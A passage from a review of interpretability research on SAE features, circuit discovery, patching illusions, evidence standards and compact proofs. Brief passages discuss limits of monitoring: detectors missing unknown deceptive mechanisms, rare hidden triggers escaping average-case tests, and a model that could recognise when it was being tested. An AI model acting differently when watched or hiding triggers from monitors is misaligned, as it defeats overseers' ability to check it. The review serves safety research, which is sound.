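| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Random seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Random seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Random seed | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Embedding models, 4,096 latents | Size, up to 131,072 | about 70% |
| Peng and colleagues | Embedding models, 16,384 latents | Training texts | 26% to 59% |

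These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Peng and colleagues' 70% is a share of the small dictionary and amounts to about 2,900 directions, or 2% of the entries in the largest SAE. Paulo and Belrose's 30% is a share of a very large dictionary, which contains mostly rarer features. A model could have a few thousand common features that nearly every SAE finds and many rarer ones that appear in only some runs, which is roughly what the recovery principle predicts.

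The comparison is still uncertain because the two studies used different networks and matching rules. Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream of a language model, where most interpretability researchers use SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

A feature that reappears in every SAE also may not be one the network uses. In the three-unit network, every good SAE with one entry finds the direction (1, 1, 1). That dictionary satisfies the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, yet it includes the idle unit h3.

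### Living with several explanations

A researcher can report every explanation that passes. For the three-unit network, "either h1 or h2 is enough" is more informative than naming one of them, because it reveals the backup. The result depends on how the researcher combines the explanations. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that most runs select, but if half the runs return {h1} and half return {h2}, neither unit appears in most of them. The union {h1, h2} is the right answer here, but in a large model the union can grow too large to be useful. Chen and colleagues' 20 runs on the indirect-object task together used 7,382 connections, over a fifth of the model, and the last run still added new ones.

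Researchers can instead add requirements so that fewer explanations pass. Wang and colleagues' completeness test does this in the three-unit network. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when the circuit had to match all of the model's output probabilities. But extra requirements need their own justification. Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers should reject an explanation merely because it has one more node than another, quite different one.

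The last option is to give up uniqueness and judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Judging an explanation by its usefulness is reasonable for an engineer who wants to steer a model or predict its errors and can check directly whether the explanation helps.

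Completeness is still needed when more than one explanation passes the same tests. Someone who knows only that {h1} is a useful explanation might zero-ablate h1 to switch the behaviour off, but the network would still reproduce x through h2. Similarly, if one dictionary has no feature for deception, another that reconstructs the activations equally well may have one. A claim that a model lacks some mechanism has to hold for all the explanations that pass, including those the search did not find.

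## Cases where the criteria give different verdicts

Five of the tests in the preceding sections each accept a different answer for the three-unit network, in which h1 and h2 back each other up and h3 is idle.

| Test | Accepted answer | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful circuit | {h1} or {h2} | The backup in the other unit |
| Complete circuit | {h1, h2} | Superfluous parts, since adding h3 does not lower the score |
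| Causal scrubbing | Any hypothesis that includes both h1 and h2 | The idleness of h3, and the rule that combines h1 and h2 |
| Reconstruction | The single direction (1, 1, 1) | Which units affect the output |
| Retraining | Any one unit, even h3 alone | Whether the original network uses that unit |

All five answers are correct if worded carefully. For example, one unit is enough when the other two are zero, no unit outside {h1, h2} affects the output, and a new readout could recover x from h3. The answers conflict only if someone reports each as "the explanation".

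In many published disagreements, different criteria give different verdicts. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about SAE features: that the dictionary recovers the true structure, that a feature's description is accurate, that the original model uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for some task. A feature can meet one of these standards and fail another. Two test results contradict each other only if the tests address the same claim on the same inputs with the same measure.

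### Features that match but never activate

Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if some direction in an SAE's dictionary points along the feature's true direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether the matching latent also activates when the feature is present. The test network packs 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal paired each of the 22 with the SAE latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature's, and presented each feature on its own 500 times.

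In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents (9%) never activated, although their similarity was above 0.999. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 (77%) never activated. Ablating a latent that is already zero changes nothing, so Bal calls these features causally inert.

The 77% is a share of all 22 best matches, most of which fell short of the usual threshold, a similarity of at least 0.9, though the paper's abstract presents it as a share of the features that passed. When Bal retrained both SAEs with tighter control of numerical randomness, 18 features passed in the degraded SAE and 3 of those (17%) were inert. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 were again inert. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, 7 of 83 concepts passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 was inert. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

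All five inert features in the retrained SAEs are inert for the same reason. The network stores some pairs of features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learns only one of those directions. Its latents can't be negative, so the latent activates for one feature of the pair and never for the other. *Feature absorption* also produces inert features, but only when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

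The two tests therefore don't contradict each other, because the matching test checks whether the dictionary contains the right line, while the activation test checks whether the latent detects the feature. They would have agreed if the matching test had kept the sign of the similarity, which is close to −1 for each inert match. The inert matches are still useful for steering. When Bal forced one inert latent to a negative value, the intended feature moved about 310 times as much as the others did on average. These features therefore count as recovered for steering the model but not for monitoring it.

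### Heads that matter but do not transfer

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put attention heads through four tests in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters:

1. *Necessity*: ablating the head damages one kind of task more than others.
2. *Decodability*: a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's activation.
3. *Restoration*: after the ablation, putting back the head's own activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
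4. *Transfer*: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

Ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on problems about clock times, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other tasks. For the most important of these heads, restoring its activation on the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

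Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt (the source) into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The activation had therefore carried over something about the prompt in general, not the instruction to add. All eight heads and groups of heads that passed the first three tests failed the fourth.

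These results are compatible, because a behaviour can depend on a head that does not determine the operation. For example, a head that marks where the clock times are would be necessary for both addition and subtraction, but moving its activation could not turn one into the other. The conflict arises when a researcher concludes that a head's role is to select addition because the head is necessary and contains information about the task.

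A failed transfer doesn't prove that the head lacks the operation either. To check the method, Quirke injected a direction already known to carry a task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The subtraction prompts were also explicit, so a head could carry "add" and the rest of the model could still override it. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, the method overrode an explicit instruction, but only one of three training runs had stored the operation compactly enough to test.

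### A patch that works through a dormant route

An interchange intervention can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units, a, b and c. For an input x, their values are a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and the output is 2b + c, which equals x. The output does not depend on a, and b is *dormant*, meaning it never varies but would affect the output if it did.

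Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in information from a run where x is 5, but only along the direction that combines a and b equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right answer for the source input, but the patch produced it by using the variation in a to activate b, while c, the unit that normally carries x, did not change.

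The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that encode which of the two names comes first. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction means the two names have equal logits on average.

| What the patch replaces | In a feed-forward block | In the residual stream |
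|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream, the running list of numbers the model keeps for each token, passes both checks. The direction in the feed-forward block loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, and replacing the block's whole activation slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after giving the block random weights.

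Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the ignored part would also make correct explanations fail. In the small network, c is the right unit, but removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the effect. However, this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, which restores the full effect. The misleading combination of a and b also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the check cannot tell it apart from c in a network with a single output. The objection is therefore right about this example, though for a different reason, and it does not overturn the GPT-2 result.

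Wu and colleagues also dispute the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about the network's structure, since x − x + x copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where rotating the hidden layer exchanges the misleading direction with the correct one. They argue that this is less plausible in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream. This part of the dispute is about which decomposition of the network to use, which patching scores cannot settle. The rest depends on which claim is being made. Changing the direction in the feed-forward block can reverse the answer, but the network probably does not normally track the names through that direction.

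Later work compares learned directions with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that patching along directions learned by distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small models. Patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it if the remaining part has the opposite effect. Suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the activation's two numbers. Patching the whole activation adds 1 to the output. Patching only the part along a direction 22.5 degrees from (1, 0) adds about (0.85, 0.35) to the activation, which raises the output by about 1.2. The increase is larger because this patch also raises the second number, which the full patch leaves unchanged.

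Most of the excess came from the training objective. In the last state before the output, directions trained to make the source's answer as likely as possible had a median effect 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the whole state's effect typically came within 3% of it.

Comparing a direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole activation flags the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block, but it also flags the one in the residual stream, for which Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence. It does not flag the combination of a and b, because patching that combination and patching all three units both give 5. An effect larger than that of the whole activation is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not define the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) supplies test cases in which researchers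 know which interventions work through the wrong mechanism, so they can score methods for detecting such interventions.

Unnatural activations alone are also a poor criterion, because ordinary patches produce them too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping single coordinates eventually produces unnatural activations in a simple geometric setting. For instance, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, a patch that takes a first coordinate of 0.9 from one input and a second coordinate of 0.9 from another gives a point outside the disc.

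### Backups and brakes

Under zero ablation, no circuit in the three-unit network is both complete by Wang and colleagues' definition and subset-minimal by Hadad and colleagues', because completeness requires the backup unit and subset-minimality excludes it. Both definitions apply to the same circuits, inputs and measure, so the requirements contradict each other, although the findings about the network do not. Someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to know about both units, but only one is needed to show the least machinery that can produce it.

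Wang and colleagues' own minimality test avoids the contradiction by allowing backups, but this makes the explanation longer. Their explanation of the indirect-object circuit includes eight backup heads.

Parts that work against the behaviour raise a different problem. Gao and Gao's enlarged circuit outperformed the intact model whether they used mean values or resampling as the replacement. They explain that the late heads outside their circuit, on balance, work against the behaviour. An explanation that omits these heads can still be complete as a list of everything that helps the model answer correctly, but not as a list of everything that determines the answer.

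### Conflicts that remain when the claim is fixed

Two researchers who agree on the exact claim can still reach different verdicts by testing it on different inputs. Gao and Gao added heads to their circuit after testing ordinary words as labels. On meaningless labels, those heads made the circuit match the intact model less closely, so the best circuit for one kind of prompt may not be the best for the other. Bal tested each feature in isolation, but a latent that is inactive in that test might still activate when several features occur together. Testing on a wider range of inputs helps, but researchers still have to decide how common each kind of input should be in the test.

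The choice of measure can also reverse a verdict. The patch in GPT-2's feed-forward block reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude from the 4.2% figure that there was nothing to find. They point out that if the right answer's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest on the wrong answer, the logit difference would shrink by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the model halfway matters even if it never changes the answer on its own.

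Accuracy can also hide a difference in effect size. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole state just before the output, and found that the learned direction had a larger effect in 1,103 combinations of task and model. In 317 of these, the two patches had the same accuracy because both produced the intended answer on every test pair.

Rare inputs cause the most persistent conflict between the criteria, because including them makes an explanation more complete but usually less compact. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that methods for finding rare concepts work by changing which examples the SAE sees or how much the rare ones count in training. These changes produce a dictionary that explains the rare cases better, but they also change the standard by which it is judged.

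Description length gives a way to estimate the size of the conflict between average-case and worst-case criteria. Suppose a mechanism acts on one text in a million, describing it takes 10,000 bits, and leaving it out adds 14 bits of prediction error each time it acts. Including it shortens the total description only after it has acted about 714 times, which takes roughly 700 million texts. On any smaller collection, the shortest description omits the mechanism, but a test based on the worst single input would reject any explanation without it. A researcher looking for a hidden trigger would use the worst case, and one who wants a short account of ordinary behaviour would use the average.

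## What evidence should support the claim to have found the concepts

A researcher who reports having found the concepts that a network uses for a behaviour is asserting five things:

1. The network represents each listed concept.
2. It uses each of them for the behaviour.
3. The list leaves out nothing that the network uses.
4. The list contains nothing superfluous.
5. Another competent search would produce the same list.

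The claim is true only if all five premises are. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only 59%. Each kind of test supports some of the premises, and each can mislead:

| Result | Premises it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept from the activations | 1 | The network may ignore the information |
| Editing the feature changes the answer as predicted | 1 and 2 | The edit may act through a normally dormant route |
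| The behaviour survives when only the listed features vary | 3 | The list may omit backups |
| Removing any single entry does damage | 2 and 4 | The entries may merely cancel each other |
| Other seeds, data and settings give the same list | 5 | An idle feature can recur in every search |

A claim should therefore be no stronger than the tests support. For example, zeroing h2 and h3 in the three-unit network shows that h1 can be enough to produce the output, but not that the output depends on h1 alone.

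### Which premises a claim needs

Whether a feature represents honesty depends partly on the examples researchers compared. If all the honest texts in a sample are also formal, "honesty" and "formality" describe the feature equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, therefore treat a label as a statement about a feature together with a set of contrasting examples. Whether the feature tracks honesty independently of formality is still a fact about the network, and researchers can test it with informal honest texts and formal dishonest ones.

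The second premise, that the network uses the concept, matters for monitoring because a detector that relies on an unused feature could stop working while the model performs as well as before. In the three-unit network, h3 is a perfect detector of x, but the output does not depend on h3. Further training could therefore change h3 without affecting the output, whereas a change that removed x from both h1 and h2 would cause errors.

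The claims "the network has no concept of X" and "we found *the* concepts" require full coverage, at least for a stated behaviour, set of inputs and tolerance. A claim such as "we found three concepts that the network uses" doesn't. Full coverage is the hardest premise to establish, and requiring it may seem unreasonable, since no science lists everything and a large model may have a long tail of rare features.

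Researchers could estimate how many features they have missed from the overlap between two independent searches, as ecologists estimate animal populations by trapping twice. If each search finds 1,000 genuine features and 400 of these appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 / 400 = 2,500. Together the searches have found 1,600, so about 900 are still missing. The method assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. But searches tend to find the same common features, so the true total is probably higher.

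Superfluous entries waste readers' time, and an engineer who tries to correct a behaviour by editing one will fail. Whether a backup counts as superfluous depends on the definition, so anyone making the claim should say whether the list includes backups.

Uniqueness is easier to defend in a weaker form, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of it. A linear classifier works equally well after an invertible linear map mixes the features, so two searches can return different individual features that are equally good for classification. Steering a model may require only the right group of dimensions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual features. A researcher who gives each entry its own name needs the strictest form, in which the individual features are unique.

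Strict thresholds can also exaggerate disagreement between training runs. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features and counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some dictionary entry passed a standard threshold. Across three random seeds, 55% of the features were recovered in some runs but not others, although the average similarity changed by at most 0.0054. Reporting the similarities would have described the results more accurately than listing the "recovered" features.

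### Published standards

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature:

| Level | Claim | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them | How accurately? |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Along which direction? |
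| 3. Identification | Researchers have recovered the direction itself, apart from its sign and scale | Does the network use it? |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with a reconstruction in place of the activation | Is the computation the same? |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Does the account predict anything new? |
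| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts internal and behavioural effects that nobody used to construct it | Does it hold on other inputs? |

The levels don't form a strict chain. A reconstruction can preserve behaviour, for example, without reproducing the original computation.

Joshi and colleagues use a ladder with three rungs, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

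1. *Association*: do certain activations predict refusal? If so, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from this layer.
2. *Intervention*: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they can say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.
3. *Counterfactual*: on a particular prompt that got past the safeguards, would a certain change have made the model refuse? If so, they can say that about this prompt, but not about others.

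The word "predicts" belongs to the first rung and "causally affects" to the second. Joshi and colleagues assign "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" to the third, because readers can take these words to mean that the model depends on the feature or that no other circuit would suffice.

One study compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. The share was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. The share averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

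These figures measure possible misreadings, not false findings. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". When Joshi and colleagues excused such conventional wording, the share fell to 47.0%. Language models did most of the classification, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the strength of the wording (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The third rung may also be easier to reach in a network than elsewhere, because a researcher can answer the counterfactual question for a given prompt and change by rerunning the prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to decide whether the change altered refusal itself or something correlated with it. As Joshi and colleagues point out, the researcher also has to specify what stays fixed, for instance whether later parts of the network may compensate for the change.

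The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues has a rubric that grades the evidence separately for four kinds of claim about SAE features:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The description is right | Selected examples that activate the feature | Difficult counterexamples, and a description that doesn't fit similar features |
| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Success on new data against a baseline with the same information |
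| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Joint activation, or an edit without controls | Changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few successful examples | Matched baselines, and measurements of side effects and persistence |

Lamsiyah and colleagues apply the rubric to features that supposedly represent abstract reasoning. These features are active on texts that contain reasoning, but some also respond to superficial cues that researchers insert. This weakens the claim that they represent reasoning, even if they are useful for steering.

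These standards cover how to grade a claim, but not who should check it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which peer review was not enough. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory explanations of how small networks learn the same mathematical operation. It was not clear that both were partly right until Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) compared them.

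Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a paper after publication and post replications and negative results too small for papers of their own. Patterns in those reviews would become guidelines, such as testing on random data to guard against cherry-picked examples. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn readers if one turned out to be false. The platform has no users yet, so its value is unproven. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

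The published standards give more guidance about single features than about lists. A feature can reach level 5 even if the list omits half of the other features. Level 4 provides some evidence about coverage, because a reconstruction that lacks something important should change the model's behaviour. But neither the six levels nor the survey's rubric tests whether researchers could drop entries from the list, so a claim of minimality needs the separate tests for circuits and dictionaries.

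### Grading one published claim

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They report that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

Part of their evidence comes from the table of attention scores between every pair of numbers, which they split into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. The strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. It hardly depends on the number doing the attending, and rises steadily with the size of the number receiving attention. The claim that the head represents size along one direction can therefore go through the six levels:

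1. *Representation.* It passes, because a number's position along this direction predicts its size.
2. *Accessibility.* It passes for a lookup table, which can recover the exact number because the score rises at every step. The rise is roughly linear, so a linear decoder would recover the number approximately.
3. *Identification.* It passes. When one pattern is so much stronger than the rest, the decomposition fixes it apart from its sign, so a second analyst would find the same one. The models from other random seeds had it too.
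4. *Functional substitution.* The evidence is partial. Zeroing the part of the attention scores that depends on position left average accuracy at 99.93%, compared with 99.92% before. This supports ignoring the order of the numbers, but a full test would keep only the size pattern in the attention scores.
5. *Causal deployment.* The weights imply that raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A direct test would raise the size signal of one token in the attention scores, leave the copying step alone, and check whether the answer switches to that token. The position ablation doesn't test this, because it removes a part that supposedly doesn't matter.
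6. *Mechanistic faithfulness.* The explanation makes predictions that researchers could check. For example, the hardest sequences should contain the largest number once and the number just below it three times. The largest number would then receive only 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

The evidence therefore firmly supports the claim that the head represents size along one direction and attends more to larger numbers. But the model finds the maximum this way only if nothing else in it interferes. Gross and colleagues applied an unusually strict test of this by trying to use the explanation to prove how accurate the model is.

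### The case for proof

A proof of this kind guarantees that the model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b. Gross and colleagues compute b from the weights with a procedure that they prove valid for every model of the same design. The simplest procedure runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. An explanation allows shortcuts that reduce the computation. The proof then assumes that the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm performance most, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*.

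A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, a higher guarantee, or both. They measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it needs:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group together numbers well below the maximum | 70.2% | 2 million |
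| The same, without the fact that some parts barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof works because attention averages over the numbers in a sequence, so if the model is right on all the related sequences with fewer distinct numbers, it is also right on the mixed sequence. The third proof uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so one worst case can stand for many small numbers.

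The last two rows show how much one extra fact can improve a bound without more computation. Suppose y is either 0 or 10, and the two terms in a sum are y and −y. The sum is always 0, but minimizing each term separately gives 0 and −10, which wrongly allows a sum of −10 because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second. If a researcher knows that the second term depends almost entirely on y, the proof can combine the part that depends on y with the first term before looking for the worst case.

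The quality of the explanation also mattered for proofs of equal length. Models whose attention came closer to the single size pattern tended to have higher guarantees. For one family of proofs, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wilson Wu and colleagues later found that a more detailed explanation of their networks also gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

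Compact proofs are attractive because nobody has to trust the explanation. If it omits something important, the guarantee weakens, and if it includes useless detail, the proof gets longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that compact proofs account for many of the qualities philosophers value in explanations. But a proof doesn't show that its concepts are the only suitable ones, since two explanations could give equally short proofs.

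The main obstacle to larger models is that worst-case errors accumulate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* extends the method to crosscoders, dictionaries that reconstruct several layers from one shared set of latents. The bound on the error at layer l is

εₗ = K · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where δₗ is the new error at that layer and K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. Real errors usually don't all line up in the most harmful way, but without knowing why, the proof has to allow for it. Gross and colleagues met the same problem inside a single attention head. When they approximated each of its matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial.

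The guarantee is also trivial for a whole language model with current crosscoders, but it is informative for a single feed-forward layer. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model, the strongest feature at a neuron contributed on average 30% of the total from all features. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one crosscoder trained with such a penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

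Researchers can also certify narrower properties. Hadad and colleagues verify that their circuits match the network throughout a region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies which components belong in a circuit and abstains on uncertain cases. Its circuits reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet when run alone, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits.

A compact proof supports the claim that a model performs at least as well as a stated bound over a precisely defined set of inputs. It can't rule out rare failures unless that bound is extremely high. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves room for errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. Excluding a trigger that affects one input in a million would take a guarantee above 99.9999%. The method also needs a scoring rule that a computer can apply, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but not for deception.

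### The case for graded evidence

For now, most claims about large models must rest on weaker evidence. Advocates of graded evidence want researchers to report the inputs, baselines and uncertainty, and to word their claims to match the evidence. Suppose eight features preserve 80% of a model's performance on one kind of prompt, random sets of eight preserve 15%, and four of five searches find the same eight. The researcher can report that the set is largely sufficient and fairly reproducible for those prompts. Calling the features "the eight concepts the model uses" would also require tests for backup mechanisms and superfluous features.

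Graded claims let later work strengthen or weaken one premise without starting again. They can also express uncertainty about what a feature means. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the search for a neuron's concept on resampled data and reports a set of candidates instead of one, with a lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right concept. The bound depends on assumptions, including that the right concept was one of the options searched and fits better than the other options by some margin.

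The main weakness of this approach is that researchers can report every number honestly and still choose the inputs, ablation and baseline that favour their explanation. Statistical reporting makes these choices visible, and Mahale's filing criterion goes further by requiring most reasonable analyses to reach the same conclusion.

Graded evidence can support a claim that a mechanism is probably rare, but not that it is absent. If a mechanism never activates on n random inputs, researchers can be 95% confident that it activates on less than about 3/n of such inputs, but this limit doesn't cover a trigger that an attacker uses deliberately.

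### The case for practical use

Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has taken a similar view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. It advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and developing new ones only if those fail.

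Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already reported in March 2025 that SAEs, a promising method, did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) initially had encouraging results using SAEs to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also doubt that reconstruction is a good guide to usefulness.

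These results are the best argument for practical tests, because the tests revealed a weakness that reconstruction scores had not. Practical tests also make it harder to mistake an impressive explanation for a useful one. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested. In that work, simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

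Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. A probe might detect harmful requests by their topic and miss harmful requests about innocent topics. Researchers can test for this with new data, but they need some idea of what the probe relies on to choose that data. Lan and colleagues add that researchers also need to define what it means for a method to work. A steering method may pass a benchmark that leaves out the cases that matter most in use.

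Others worry about what this approach discourages. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, only work that beats them survives, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team does allow curiosity-driven projects, but recommends limiting their time and validating them on a proxy task.

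Practical success supports the claim that a tool works on a stated task and dataset, compared with stated alternatives. This can justify using a detector as one safeguard among several, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept named in the detector's label. If a simpler method outperforms an SAE, that doesn't show the SAE's features are wrong, since they could be accurate but unnecessary for the task.

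Usefulness also can't show that a model has no deceptive mechanism, because a detector that catches every known example of deception may miss an unknown kind. Nanda accepts a similar limit in the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability. The pragmatic position therefore gives up the claim that no such mechanism exists and offers no other way to support it.
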